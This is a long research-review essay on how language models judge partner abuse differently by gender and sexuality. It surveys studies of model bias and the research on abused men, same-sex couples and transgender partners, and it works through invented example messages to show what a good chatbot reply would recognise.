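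*Virtual Judgments* (Lam and Mesch, 2026) compared partner violence with other crimes. According to Bolzoni and Capraro, several current models recommended more lenient treatment for women who had abused a partner, but not for women who had committed other types of offence. The stereotype of a male abuser and a female victim would produce this pattern. Concern for female victims would too, if the offender's partner was always of the opposite sex. General leniency towards female offenders would not, because it would also apply to other crimes.

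Both people and models can recommend different sentences for different groups without the disparity showing in their stated reasons. In Morris and Frederick (2021), *Validating the Gender Gap in Domestic Violence Sentencing*, participants read invented police reports of a man or a woman attacking someone of the opposite sex. They gave the men longer prison sentences, but the reasons they offered did not differ. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?*, which covers several types of offence, six models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ ones, and none of their explanations mentioned sexual orientation.

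A model asked for sentencing advice is told that a crime took place and who committed it, so, as in the nuclear dilemma, it does not have to do the hard part of recognising abuse. These studies are relevant to what a chatbot might say about the seriousness of an assault, but they provide little evidence about whether it would notice coercive control.

### Whether training widens the gap

Knowing which stage of training produces this bias would help developers, but two studies that compared models with different training seem to disagree. Levy and colleagues concluded that safety training reduces the bias, while Si and colleagues found that post-training often makes models harsher on men.

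Levy and colleagues' conclusion rests on a series of OpenAI models. The woman won 82% of disputes with text-davinci-002 and 74% with text-davinci-003, neither of which had any reported safety training. She won 66% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had safety training. But the rate had already fallen by about as much between the two earlier models, so something other than safety training can reduce the bias. Newer models in a series also differ in their data and sometimes in their size. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no pair of models that differed only in safety training.

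Their other models don't support the conclusion either. The woman won an average of 61% of disputes with the four remaining models that lacked safety training, and 62% with the seven that had it. Llama 3 had safety training and favoured the woman in 68% of disputes, compared with 55% for the Llama 2 model of the same size.

Si and colleagues made a closer comparison using versions of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. These included a 4-billion-parameter "base" model, trained only to predict text, and an "instruct" model of the same size that has also been through post-training. The table gives the results for the stories about couples, with Gemini scoring the replies.

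| Qwen3 version | Man fully blamed | Woman fully blamed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 19.0% | 15.7% | 3.3 points |
| 1.7 billion | 24.3% | 15.7% | 8.5 points |
| 4 billion | 40.7% | 17.0% | 23.6 points |
| 8 billion | 40.0% | 14.4% | 25.6 points |
| 4 billion, base | 19.3% | 11.8% | 7.5 points |
| 4 billion, instruct | 48.9% | 23.3% | 25.6 points |
| 4 billion, thinking | 71.5% | 33.1% | 38.4 points |

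The gap in blame is more than three times as wide in the instruct model as in the base model. This could be partly because the instruct model blames everyone more, which leaves more room for a difference. The odds of full blame are less affected by this, and they show a larger difference in the instruct model too. They were 1.8 times as high for a man as for a woman in the base model and 3.1 times as high in the instruct model. The base model used about one more punitive word for women than for men, while the instruct model used about three more for men than for women.

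The base model already blamed men more, so some of the bias probably comes from the training text and some from post-training. This conclusion is tentative because a base model may continue the story instead of giving advice, and a blame score for such a reply doesn't mean much. The effect of post-training was also mixed in the stories about coworkers and strangers, where it narrowed the gap in punitive wording from 3.2 words to 1.2 but slightly widened the gap in full blame.

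The two studies may have reached different results because they compared different kinds of models. Levy's models had all been trained to follow instructions, so that study compared assistants with each other. Si and colleagues compared an assistant with a program that only continues text. Turning a model into an assistant could make it more likely to lecture men, and safety training could then slightly reduce the difference.

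### Larger models and models that reason

Si and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased. Among the Qwen3 models, the gap in blame grows from 3 points in the smallest to 24 in the 4-billion-parameter version, but barely grows after that. The smallest model hardly criticised anyone, averaging a third of a punitive word per reply, so its small gap does not show that it is fair. A 235-billion-parameter instruct model from the same family had a wider gap in blame than the 4-billion one (32.5 points against 25.6) but narrower gaps in sympathy and correction.

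By contrast, Levy and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 2 favoured the woman less. She won 69% of disputes with the 7-billion-parameter version, 56% with the 13-billion and 55% with the 70-billion. They did not find this pattern in a larger set of disputes written by GPT-4. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how evenly a model will treat women and men.

The "thinking" version of Qwen3, which reasons before it answers, showed more gender bias when judging couples than the instruct version of the same size. Its gap in blame between women and men was 38 points, compared with 26 for the instruct version. It also gave women 27 points more sympathy than men, compared with 18. For coworkers and strangers, however, its gap in blame was about half as wide as the instruct version's.

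Sharma and colleagues tested a similar pair, Qwen-32B and a DeepSeek model that adds reasoning to a Qwen model of that size. The swaps changed 19% of Qwen's verdicts and 6% of DeepSeek's. The lower rate is weak evidence of less bias, because DeepSeek blamed the writer in just 4% of cases, against 25% for Qwen, and so had few verdicts to change. When a verdict did change, it favoured the woman 64% of the time in both models.

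## Men abused by women

Men whose wives or girlfriends abuse them often blame themselves. For *Examining Men's Experiences of Abuse From a Female Intimate Partner*, Dixon, Treharne and colleagues (2020) held online focus groups with 41 such men in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Many had felt responsible for their partner's behaviour and kept changing their own in the hope of calming her down. They attributed her violence to insecurity, a death in the family or postnatal depression. One man's partner called her violent side "the monster", as if it were separate from her.

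Spikol, McGlinchey and Armour (2026), in *Experiences and Impacts of Intimate Partner Violence Against Men in Northern Ireland*, found similar accounts among ten men. The men had put the early signs of abuse down to pre-wedding nerves, stress, pregnancy or illness. Two said that a man should more or less expect a slap or a push from an angry girlfriend, and one gave this as his reason for not telling his doctor. Several had thought that "domestic abuse" meant only physical violence, and learned about coercive control after they left.

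A man who thinks this way may ask for help on his partner's behalf. *I Have Guys Call Me and Say 'I Can't Be the Victim of Domestic Abuse'* draws on interviews with all four call handlers at a British helpline for men. One said many callers want help for their wives and don't want the marriage to end. Another described men who had bandaged their own stab wounds, avoided hospital and were still making excuses for the women who stabbed them.

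Men may also not mention fear. Dixon and colleagues cite a study of 14 Irish men in a support group who expressed no fear and described themselves as having power and control. But some of the nine men in a Canadian study talked about their fears, and so did several of the men in Northern Ireland. When a message doesn't mention fear, the writer may not be afraid, or he may think a man shouldn't admit being afraid.

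*Male Abuse Survivors on Outreach and Public Education* (Douglas, Celi and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same focus groups, points out that abused women also make excuses for their partners and blame themselves. Many of the men had the further difficulty that they had never thought of men as possible victims. Some realised what was happening when they looked at photographs or recordings they had made, or when they saw a child copy their partner's behaviour. Others saw abuse in the media and mentally switched the victim's gender. A chatbot could suggest the same exercise by asking a man what he would think if his sister's boyfriend treated her this way.

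All these men had recognised the abuse by the time researchers interviewed them, and most were recruited through support organisations or similar networks. An abused man asking a chatbot for relationship advice may be years away from recognising the abuse. The interviews are still the best guide to how he might describe his relationship, although counselling and hindsight have probably made the men's accounts clearer than their thinking was at the time.

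### Tactics that depend on his being a man

Martin and Panteloudakis (2019), in *Toolkit for Work with Male Victims of Domestic Abuse*, list abuse that men have reported to the Men's Advice Line, a helpline run by the British charity Respect. Women could have reported most of it, including partners who monitor their calls, cut them off from friends or coerce them into sex. Other tactics work better against men, and a reader who expects a male abuser may not recognise them as abuse.

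An abusive woman may threaten to call the police and accuse her partner of being the abuser. She may add that nobody will believe him because he is a man. The threat frightens him only if he thinks other people assume that the man is the abuser, so a chatbot that treats him as the aggressor makes her threat more believable. An American man in the focus groups said his partner had learned that the police were "her ally", even when he was the one who called them.

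All ten men in Spikol and colleagues' study in Northern Ireland said that their partners had made false allegations, which included child abuse, stalking and partner abuse. One reported 79 police visits since moving into his flat. However, the researchers counted an allegation as false if the man said it was, and an abusive man might call a true allegation false.

*A Self-report Measure of Legal and Administrative Aggression within Intimate Relationships* (Hines, Douglas and Berger, 2015) uses the term "legal and administrative aggression" for manipulating courts and other official systems to harm a partner. The researchers built a questionnaire from male victims' accounts and tested it on 611 men who had sought help and 1,601 men from the general population. Dixon and colleagues cite a survey by Hines and Douglas, also of 611 men who had sought help, in which 79% reported this kind of aggression,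 more than the 72% who reported an injury. Hines and colleagues had not yet validated the questionnaire for women, so there is no comparable figure for abused women, who may well face this aggression as often.

When a man describes this aggression to a chatbot, it can look like an ordinary separation. One man in Northern Ireland said he had paid £2,000 for lawyers at hearings that were repeatedly adjourned, and that his ex-partner, who had legal aid, then withdrew her applications. A chatbot would need to ask him whether there had been other hearings like these and what she had said she wanted from them.

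Threats about children are especially effective. One of the British call handlers said that most fathers who stay do so largely because their partners tell them they will never see their children again. Fathers have some reason to believe this threat. *Male Victims’ Experiences With and Perceptions of the Criminal Justice Response* cites a study of separating families in which mothers received custody in 76.5% of cases and fathers in 6.5%. These figures don't prove that courts are biased, because they don't show what the parents wanted or who had been looking after the children, but a frightened father is unlikely to take that into account.

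Some women ridicule a man's masculinity, telling him that a real man would earn more or satisfy her in bed. Some also control his money. A call handler remembered a factory worker whose partner emptied his account every payday and gave him £10 a week for fuel. When he worked overtime and the fuel ran out, he walked six miles each way. If he had asked a chatbot how to budget better, it might have responded as if the couple were just short of money.

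Physical violence by a smaller partner is easy to dismiss. A six-foot man in Northern Ireland said the police looked at him and his 5'2" partner and told him he should be able to handle himself. According to Martin and Panteloudakis, violent women are more likely to use whatever is to hand than to rely on strength alone. Men report being attacked with boiling water, with knives and while asleep, and being large does not protect them from these attacks as it might in a fist fight.

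### Where men go for help

Male victims seek help less often than female victims, and estimates vary widely. Douglas and colleagues cite surveys in which 55% of male victims in Canada and 32% in Australia had looked for help. In the United States, 1.5% of male victims had spoken to a crisis hotline, compared with 6.1% of female victims. Men who do seek help are more likely than women to go to friends and family. *Help seeking by male victims of domestic violence and abuse*, a review of 12 interview and survey studies, identifies three closely related obstacles: fear of disclosing the abuse, the challenge to the man's masculinity, and his commitment to the relationship.

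Official responses have sometimes made things worse. Most of the Northern Irish men's dealings with the police were negative. Several had called for protection during an attack, but their partners accused them and the police arrested them. A Canadian in the focus groups rang a women's assault helpline to ask if there was anyone he could talk to, and was told to work things out on his own. *Black, Asian and Minority Ethnic men’s experiences of gender-based violence*, a review of British research, describes men who felt that helplines blamed them or treated them as suspects, and some of these men decided never to ask for help again.

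Other men got the help they needed. Police in Northern Ireland removed some abusive partners from the home, and a Canadian officer sent one man straight to the courthouse for support, telling him, "This is going to kill you." The interviews can't show how often services turn men away, because the researchers recruited many of the men through organisations for male victims. But they show why a man might try a chatbot first, or after everything else has failed.

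### One man's message, step by step

This message is invented, but most of its details resemble the men's accounts: "My wife's been really stressed since the baby came and I keep setting her off. Last night she threw a pan of hot water at me. It only caught my arm, and I'm twice her size so I can hardly complain! I grabbed her wrists to stop her doing it again. Now she says if I ever leave she'll tell the police I beat her and I'll never see my son. How do I stop winding her up?"

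A model first has to detect that something is wrong, and here the question is misleading. The obvious answer is advice for tired parents, such as sharing the night feeds, picking a calm moment to talk and listening without getting defensive. That might help another couple, but giving it here would mean accepting that he caused the attack and ignoring the threat. Human services can make this mistake too. According to *Violence against men in intimate partnerships in Dédougou, Burkina Faso*, social welfare officials there get an injured man treated, then try to reconcile the couple, and may involve the police or courts only if that fails. They do at least speak to each partner separately, which a chatbot cannot do.

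Naming the abuse is fairly simple once the model has recognised it. Throwing hot water at a man is assault, and threatening to take his son away if he leaves is an attempt to control him. The model can say both without calling him a victim, a word some men in the focus groups disliked because it made them feel powerless. It should also ask whether his partner has done or said anything like this before.

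The assumption that abusers are men could do most damage when a model has to work out who is abusing whom. The model could mistake an abused man for the abuser because he is twice his wife's size and grabbed her wrists. Prama and colleagues kept only posts that made clear who the victim and the abuser were, and the models still detected abuse less often when a woman abused a man than when a man did.

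Martin and Panteloudakis ask which partner lives under the other's control, which is a better test than who used force. A victim may fight back and leave the abuser with scratches. By this man's account, he used force after the hot water, to prevent more of it, and she made all the threats. The model should therefore treat him as the person being abused, but be ready to revise that judgement if he adds something that doesn't fit.

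He never says that he is afraid, so the model can't judge the danger by his fear alone. Under English law, as Martin and Panteloudakis explain, controlling behaviour can count as having a serious effect if the victim has feared violence at least twice, or if serious alarm or distress has substantially changed the victim's daily life. The model can therefore ask how his daily life has changed. A man who says he isn't scared may readily explain that he no longer sees his friends and sleeps in the spare room. The model also needs to ask where the baby was when she threw the water, whether she has ever picked up a knife and whether he has thought of killing himself. Several of the men in Northern Ireland had been suicidal, including one who had already tied the rope.

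An adequate reply would start by asking, "How is your arm? Are you and your son safe right now?" It would then tell him that stress may explain his wife's temper but he didn't make her throw the water, and that her threat is serious. It should ask only one or two of the other questions at a time, because a long list might drive him away. It could suggest that he have the burn treated, tell someone he trusts, and keep photographs and dated notes where his wife won't find them. If she attacks again, getting out of reach and calling for help is safer than holding her wrists, which could injure her and support an accusation against him. He also needs legal advice about his son before he moves out, and contact details for a service that accepts men.

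The reply should also address his concern for his wife. She may really have postnatal depression, and a doctor could help her. But treatment takes time, and the reply shouldn't suggest that he and the baby will be safe once she makes an appointment.

### Should a chatbot ask about his own violence?

Specialists who support abused men do ask them about their own behaviour. Martin and Panteloudakis report that about one in ten callers who present themselves as victims seem to be in an unhappy relationship without abuse. Other callers are abusers who feel wronged because their partner fought back. In one of the toolkit's examples, a man complains that the police wrongly arrested him and points to the scratches his girlfriend gave him. He explains only after more questions that she was on the floor because he had been kicking her. His first account would have sounded much like the story about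 the hot water.

A chatbot that never asked a man who reported abuse what he had done himself would sometimes help him to portray his victim as the abuser. Dixon and colleagues cite a survey of 712 men in an American emergency department, in which 221 said that a partner had abused them. Of those, 77 (35%) said that they had also abused a partner. The survey doesn't show how many of the 77 were defending themselves. VAWnet, an American online library on violence against women, notes that women are far more likely than men to use force against a partner in self-defence.

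These are good reasons to ask, but they apply to women too. Martin and Panteloudakis say that workers assess callers to avoid unwittingly helping perpetrators, "male or female". Women who have fought back also need advice that takes this into account, because using force can provoke a worse attack or lead to their arrest. If a chatbot asks only men whether they have been violent, only men will be prompted to admit it, and their conversations will seem to confirm that men are the violent ones.

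A terrified woman may hear the question as an accusation, as may a terrified man, particularly if the police have already laughed at him. The chatbot can reduce this risk by asking about safety first and then asking neutrally, "What happened just before that, and what did each of you do?" The question may be more likely to expose an abuser when the writer is a man, but it is only one neutral sentence, so there is no need to reserve it for men.

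Developers could test for a double standard by swapping the genders in the hot-water message. They would compare how often the model asks about the writer's own violence in each version, and how often it does so before asking whether the writer is safe.

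## Abuse in same-sex couples

A reader who expects a male abuser and a female victim can assign the roles in a straight couple by gender, rightly or wrongly, but can't do this with two women or two men. The reader may fail to see that they are a couple, mistake the abuse for a fight between equals, or assume that the bigger or more masculine partner is the abuser.

A chatbot could make any of these errors when responding to this invented message from a woman: "I live with Jess and we've been fighting a lot. She's tiny, so people laugh when I say she scares me. She says if I move out she'll tell my parents about us, and nobody at our club will believe me because they're all her friends. On Friday she hid my keys so I couldn't leave, and I smashed her phone. How do we stop fighting?"

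A chatbot that mistook the women for flatmates might suggest house rules. If it saw a fight between equals, it might tell them both to cool off and apologise. If it judged by size which woman was the aggressor, it might advise the writer to work on her anger. In all three cases, it would miss that Jess is the one making threats and stopping her partner from leaving.

A detection rate can reveal only some of these errors. If a model treats a couple as flatmates, the rate should fall, since violence between flatmates isn't partner abuse, but the rate wouldn't show why it had fallen. If the model treats the abuse as a fight between equals, the rate falls only if the model answers that nobody is being abused. An answer that the women are abusing each other still counts as a correct detection. Identifying the wrong partner as the abuser doesn't affect the rate.

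### Flatmates, friends or a couple

Prama and colleagues tested for the flatmate error by asking the models whether each relationship was romantic. For three of the four models, the share of "romantic" answers varied by less than 1.5 percentage points between the four types of couple. The fourth, Llama, answered "romantic" for 73.4% of the stories about two women, 76.7% and 77.8% of the two straight versions, and 79.3% of the stories about two men. A model that was generally worse at recognising same-sex couples would have scored low for the men too. None of the gender effects on this question was statistically significant.

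The test was probably easy, because people posting on a relationship forum tend to make clear they are writing about a partner. But someone who hides her relationship from her family may also be vague with a chatbot and write only "the girl I live with".

A model can also recognise that two people are a couple but make the couple straight. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite 640 short texts as journalism or comedy. In one text, Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", which GPT-4o changed to "her husband". When a writer of unstated sex complained that Emma had broken up with them, Gemini called Emma "his partner". In another rewrite, Gemini had a woman named Kelsey agree to make "an honest man" of a writer who hadn't said they were a man. These mistakes were rare. Together with several other kinds of gender mistake, they affected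 2.2% of the data, and both models are now old.

In a message about abuse, this mistake could be worse than missing the couple altogether. A woman who writes "my girlfriend hid my keys and I smashed her phone" hasn't stated her own sex. If the model assumes that anyone with a girlfriend is a man, it will read this as a man smashing a woman's phone, and the gendered script would suggest that the victim is the abuser. Audits that state both people's sex, such as Prama and colleagues', can't detect this mistake.

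### A fight between equals

People often excuse violence in same-sex couples. They may see violence between men as normal masculine behaviour and play down violence by women, according to research cited in *Affective Barriers to Accessing Professionalized Intimate Partner Violence Services Among LGBTQ People*.

An experiment on straight couples shows that people readily blame both partners. For *But, Who Is the Victim Here?*, Hine, Noku and colleagues (2020) gave 178 students in England a story about Mark and Kelly, who are the same height and weight and are both abusive during an argument. In some versions, one partner commits three abusive acts and the other commits one. In the rest, each commits three.

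| Who commits more abuse | Kelly is the victim | Both are victims | Mark is the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 45.3% | 51.6% | 3.1% |
| Neither | 37.3% | 62.7% | 0% |
| Kelly | 18.5% | 61.1% | 20.4% |

More than half the students chose "both" in every version, even when one partner committed three of the four acts. Most of the others chose Kelly unless she was clearly the more abusive partner. In a same-sex couple, readers can't choose between the partners based on their sex, so even more readers might choose "both", though Hine and colleagues didn't test this.

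"Both" is sometimes a fair answer. Hine and colleagues cite a review of 48 studies in which 59.6% of the violence between partners went in both directions. But even when both use force, one may control the other, and the controlled partner's violence may be what Johnson calls resistance. A chatbot could fairly tell Jess's partner that smashing a phone was wrong, but it would fail her if it didn't also ask about the keys.

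### Judging by size and masculinity

When Mark and Kelly were equally abusive, 54.2% of the students named only Mark as the perpetrator and 6.8% named only Kelly. His size can't explain this, because she was just as big. When a couple is two women or two men, a reader who wants to treat one partner as "the man" has to go by cues such as height, clothes or who earns more.

In *Configuration, Not Content*, Feige, Luke and Ask (2026) describe earlier research in which people held feminine-looking female abusers less responsible than masculine-looking ones. For their own study, they asked 161 British and American adults to describe the stereotypes that most people hold about abuse in each of four types of couple. The descriptions had a similar overall structure, but people connected the details differently for each type. This suggests that people adapt one familiar story to each type of couple.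 It's weaker evidence of what the participants themselves believed, since the question was about other people's stereotypes.

Whether language models also use masculinity to judge which partner is the abuser is an open question. Prama and colleagues' questionnaire called one person "the perpetrator", so it did not test how models make that judgement. A better test would ask models who is controlling whom in a story about two women, changing only which of them is tall, has short hair or works on a building site. Height is a reasonable clue to who could do more damage in a fight, but it is very little help in identifying who is controlling the other, for example by hiding her keys.

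### Threats that depend on being gay or bisexual

Many advocates explain abuse with the Power and Control Wheel, a diagram from Duluth, Minnesota, that groups an abuser's tactics. Its original wording described abusers as men and victims as women. Roe and Jagodinsky's *Gay, Lesbian, Bisexual and Trans Power and Control Wheel* drops that assumption and adds tactics that depend on prejudice. In the version the University of Wisconsin–Madison published as *Power and Control Wheel for Lesbian, Gay, Bisexual and Trans Relationships*, the outer ring consists of heterosexism (treating straight relationships as the only normal ones), homophobia, biphobia and transphobia.

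The American psychologists Julie Woulfe and Lisa Goodman developed a scale to measure "identity abuse". According to *Interpersonal Victimization and Post-Traumatic Stress Among Transgender and Gender Expansive People*, the scale covers threats to reveal someone's identity, slurs, unwanted public affection and being cut off from LGBTQ people. It also includes questioning the victim's identity and claiming that the victim deserves abuse because of it. Some of these acts look harmless out of context. Holding hands in the street is affectionate in most couples, but it can be a threat to a man whose colleagues don't know he is gay.

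The best-known tactic of abuse specific to same-sex couples is threatening to "out" a partner, which means revealing their sexuality without their consent. The victim may lose a job, a home or their family. If Jess threatens to out her partner to the partner's parents to stop her from leaving, a chatbot might offer advice on coming out to them. That advice treats the parents as the problem and overlooks Jess's coercion. The threat also makes it harder to get help, because telling anyone about the abuse means telling them about the relationship.

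Abusers may also say that nobody will believe a gay or bisexual victim. The wheel includes other excuses, such as calling the abuse "mutual" or "just fighting", or claiming that women can't abuse women and men can't abuse men. A chatbot that wrongly describes the relationship as two people fighting would repeat the abuser's account.

Another tactic is to deny that the victim is "really" gay or bisexual. This can sound like ordinary jealousy, especially when the victim has an ex of the opposite sex. The victim may feel pressure to prove their sexuality, perhaps by dropping a friend or agreeing to sex, so a chatbot should ask what happens after the accusation.

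An abuser can isolate a partner more easily in a small community. If a town has one gay bar and the abuser's friends run it, leaving the relationship may mean losing everyone who knew about it. Someone in that position might well try a chatbot. Some of the LGBTQ+ people surveyed in *I had nobody to turn to* (Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did so when they felt they had no one else.

An abuser can also use children as leverage. The wheel includes threats to tell an ex-spouse or the authorities that a parent is gay so that they will take the children away. In some places, a woman who has raised a child from birth with her partner has little legal claim if she neither gave birth to nor adopted the child. Her partner can then threaten that she will never see the child again if she leaves. Because the law varies so much, a chatbot should ask where she lives and whether she is a legal parent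 before it reassures her or confirms the threat.

### How lesbian and bisexual women judge psychological abuse

People in these communities don't always condemn such behaviour strongly. In *Perceptions of Psychological Intimate Partner Violence*, Islam (2021) used the adapted wheel to write three stories about female couples and showed them to 104 bisexual and 79 lesbian women in the United States. In one, Maria remarks that a man is attractive, and Erica spends the rest of the day claiming Maria must be straight. In another, Sonia is upset that Michelle is having dinner with colleagues and drives over to pick her up. In the third, Alisha suspects Tonya of cheating and makes her hand over her social media passwords.

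The women rated each character's behaviour on a seven-point scale from "not okay" to "okay". Both groups disapproved of the abusive partners' behaviour, but lesbian women did so less strongly. Their ratings averaged 3.20, compared with 2.62 among bisexual women, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. Islam suggests that relationship history may play a part, since fewer of the bisexual women had been in an adult relationship with a woman. Erica's accusation, which uses Maria's past with a man against her, may also have bothered bisexual readers more.

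Women who had suffered more discrimination over their sexuality tended to be more lenient towards the abusers (a correlation of 0.23), as did women who felt more negatively about their own sexuality (0.24). These correlations are weak and don't show that stigma caused the leniency. The study included no straight couples, so it also can't show whether the women would have judged a boyfriend more harshly. A comparison with straight couples could make Alisha a man without changing anything else in her story, but it couldn't do the same with Erica, because her accusation would make no sense coming from a boyfriend.

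### What models assume about couples

There is little evidence on how chatbots advise same-sex couples. A November 2026 review by Shekarchi, Eleuteri and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth*, has a section on language models' heterosexual assumptions, but the studies in that section cover health, rights and emotional support. In one, eight models gave supportive but generic replies to posts by young queer people. Elsewhere, the review describes interviews with 31 adults, 18 of them LGBTQ+, who valued chatbots' acceptance but said the replies occasionally assumed that people are straight. None of this work tests whether a chatbot recognises an abusive partner.

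The wording of a message may affect how a model responds, as well as the couple it describes. Tint, in *Guardrails, not Guidance*, found that models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3 gave replies with more negative emotion to prompts containing LGBTQ+ slang, while they could give neutral or corrective replies to prompts that assumed everyone is straight. So a model may object to an obvious heterosexual assumption and still respond worse to the way some gay people write.

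Fiction shows more clearly which couples a model writes by default. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, and the typical story featured a woman in a relationship with a man. Starting the story with "his partner" produced more same-sex couples, but the model sometimes switched the nurse to a woman. Gemini made a similar change when it assumed that Emma's partner was a man.

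Newer models seem to write about same-sex couples without difficulty when a prompt asks for them. *Safe but scripted* (Lai, 2026) compared 120 everyday romance stories by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and found no overt bias, such as downgrading the relationship. The stories did follow flattering stereotypes, in which female couples provided an emotional haven and male couples built a future together.

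### Better recognition or a stereotype?

Prama and colleagues did not find the general drop in abuse detection that would be expected if models overlooked same-sex couples. The evidence that models detect abuse more often in these couples comes mainly from Llama, since Gemini's same-sex results are unreliable.

*Stigma and Mental Health of Sexual Minority Women Former Victims* cites a US survey in which 43.8% of lesbian women and 35% of heterosexual women had experienced rape, physical violence or stalking by a partner. The odds are about 1.4 times as high for lesbian women. Llama's odds of detecting abuse were similarly about 1.5 times as high for two women as for a woman with a man. Despite this similarity, Llama's answers don't seem to be based on abuse statistics, because its detection rates were nearly equal for women and men in straight couples.

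Another possible explanation is that models stereotype same-sex couples as troubled. *Unequal Voices* (2025) hints at such a stereotype, since a Qwen3.5 model's texts about housing mentioned eviction more often for queer people than for others. Lai's stories, some of which Llama 4 wrote, point the other way. If Llama associates relationships between women with emotional refuge, it should be slower to infer abuse in them. Both findings could still be true, because a model might write sweet stories about gay couples yet infer abuse more readily when they ask for advice.

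Llama found physical abuse in 3.4% of stories about women, whether the partner was a man or a woman. But it found emotional abuse in 33.0% of stories with a male partner and 41.8% with a female one, and the gap for psychological abuse was about as large. Llama therefore seems to have applied a lower threshold for reporting abuse between two women when the behaviour was open to interpretation. It may have reported abuse between women where there was none, or missed the same abuse when the partner was a man.

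Llama is slightly more likely to have missed abuse in the straight version, because Prama and colleagues kept only posts with a clear victim and perpetrator. But some of those posts may have been about cheating or other bad behaviour that falls short of abuse. A fairer test would also include ordinary quarrels, such as those about money or housework, and change the partners' genders in those too. If Llama also found more abuse in the quarrels when both partners were women, it would be wrongly flagging lesbian relationships as abusive. A woman who asked how to share the housework with her girlfriend might then get a warning about abuse that a straight woman would not.

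## Abuse of transgender partners

A transgender person's gender differs from the sex on their original birth certificate, while a cisgender person's matches it. Transgender people suffer the same kinds of partner abuse as everyone else, but an abuser can also exploit their transition, meaning the social, medical or legal steps they take to live in their gender. A wife might hide her transgender husband's testosterone. A chatbot that looks only for the usual signs of abuse could mistake this for a medical problem or a strained marriage.

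### How common it is

*Intimate Partner Violence in Transgender Populations* (Peitzmeier, Malik and colleagues, 2020) combined 74 data sets covering 49,966 transgender people. Across studies, a median of 37.5% had experienced physical violence by a partner in their lifetime, and a median of 25.0% had experienced sexual violence. The medians for the past year were 16.7% and 10.8%.

The researchers compared transgender with cisgender people using only studies that had enrolled both. Transgender people were 1.7 times as likely to have experienced any partner violence, 2.2 times as likely to have experienced physical violence and 2.5 times as likely to have experienced sexual violence. They were also at higher risk than cisgender women alone. Their risk did not differ significantly by the sex they were assigned at birth.

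A newer Californian survey found a larger gap. In 2023, Closson, Boyce and colleagues asked 3,560 adults about 22 kinds of abuse by a partner, including emotional abuse and control (*Physical, Sexual, and Intimate Partner Violence Among Transgender and Gender-Diverse Individuals*, 2024).

| Group | Respondents | Any partner abuse in the past year | Physical or sexual abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender men | 52 | 47% | 31% |
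| Transgender women | 35 | 18% | 12% |
| Nonbinary people | 64 | 16% | 4% |
| Cisgender women | 1,978 | 5% | 3% |
| Cisgender men | 1,431 | 5% | 3% |

After adjusting for age, the researchers estimated transgender men's risk at 6.7 times that of cisgender women, and transgender women's at 3.2 times. But the samples are tiny. Ten of the 35 transgender women (29%) reported abuse, which became 18% when the researchers weighted the answers to match California's population. The response rate in the randomly recruited part of the survey was 5%. The survey is therefore weak evidence that transgender men are at greater risk than transgender women, a difference the larger review did not find. There is still good reason to look again at transgender men because, as Closson and colleagues point out, much of the earlier research drew on HIV funding, which favoured studies of transgender women.

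Other studies have larger but less representative samples. Santos, McFarland and Wilson (2025), in *Prevalence and correlates of sexual intimate partner violence among trans women*, report that 36% of 629 transgender women around San Francisco had experienced sexual violence by a partner. The participants had recruited one another in 2016 and 2017. According to *LGBTQ+ Adult Sexual Violence Critical Scoping Review*, most research on sexual violence against transgender people uses small American convenience samples.

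Reviews that include different studies can produce inconsistent estimates. A global review, summarised in Outrage Magazine's *Experiences of interpersonal violence highly prevalent among transgender, gender-diverse adults globally*, estimated that 35.9% of transgender people had experienced physical violence by anyone, including strangers and police. That is lower than Peitzmeier and colleagues' median for partners alone. The evidence that transgender people are at higher risk is strong, but nobody knows precisely how much higher.

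The US national crime survey that provided the first section's figures for gay and bisexual people no longer includes questions about gender identity. The Justice Department removed them after an executive order, so researchers will be unable to identify transgender victims in the survey, according to the Williams Institute's *Erasure of Anti-Trans Violence Data in the United States* (2026).

### Tactics that exploit prejudice

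In *Toward the conceptualization and measurement of transphobia-driven intimate partner violence*, Maclin, Peitzmeier and colleagues (2024) propose the term "transphobia-driven" for abuse that uses prejudice against transgender people. The abuser doesn't have to share the prejudice. A threat to out a partner to their employer works if the employer is prejudiced, even when the person making the threat is also transgender.

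Some abusers hide or destroy the things a partner needs for transition, such as hormones, prostheses or a binder (a tight garment that flattens the chest). If a man can't bear to be seen without his binder, hiding it can keep him indoors without physical restraint. Taking away his testosterone interrupts changes he may have waited years for. If his partner then offers to look after the supply, he has to stay on good terms with her to get his next dose.

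An abuser can punish a partner by using the wrong name or pronouns. This becomes a form of control when it depends on the partner's obedience. For example, an abuser may call a trans man "she" after an argument and "he" again once he apologises, which teaches him that he has to earn acceptance at home. The phrase "conditional affirmation" describes this well. It appears in the subtitle of *Trans Birth Parents' Experiences of Domestic Violence* (2024), a study of men and nonbinary people who have carried their own children.

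An abuser may also threaten to reveal that a partner is transgender, which works much like a threat to reveal that someone is gay. Someone who transitioned long ago may have colleagues and neighbours who don't know, and telling them can't be undone. The threat can also keep a victim from calling the police, who might ask about it in front of others.

Another tactic is to tell the victim that nobody else would want a transgender partner. Many transgender people have already been rejected for being transgender, so the claim is easy to believe. The title of Ravi's (2025) thesis on transgender women, *If you feel your options are limited, you'll endure even more*, quotes one woman's description of the effect. When a user repeats the claim to a chatbot, it may look like low self-esteem, particularly if the user now believes it and no longer mentions that their partner said it first.

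An abuser can also use documents, immigration status and children to control a transgender partner. If a woman's partner keeps her new passport, she may have to show one with her old name and sex whenever she rents a room or opens a bank account. If her visa depends on the relationship, leaving could mean deportation to a country where she would be in danger. An abuser may tell a parent that no judge would give custody to someone who has transitioned.

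### Measuring these acts

Ordinary questionnaires can miss all of this. *Exposure to intimate partner violence and subsequent substance use* used a common one, E-HITS, which covers how often a partner has hurt, insulted, threatened, screamed at or sexually forced the respondent. Each answer is scored from 1 to 5. Someone whose partner threw away their hormones but did none of those five things would get the lowest possible total.

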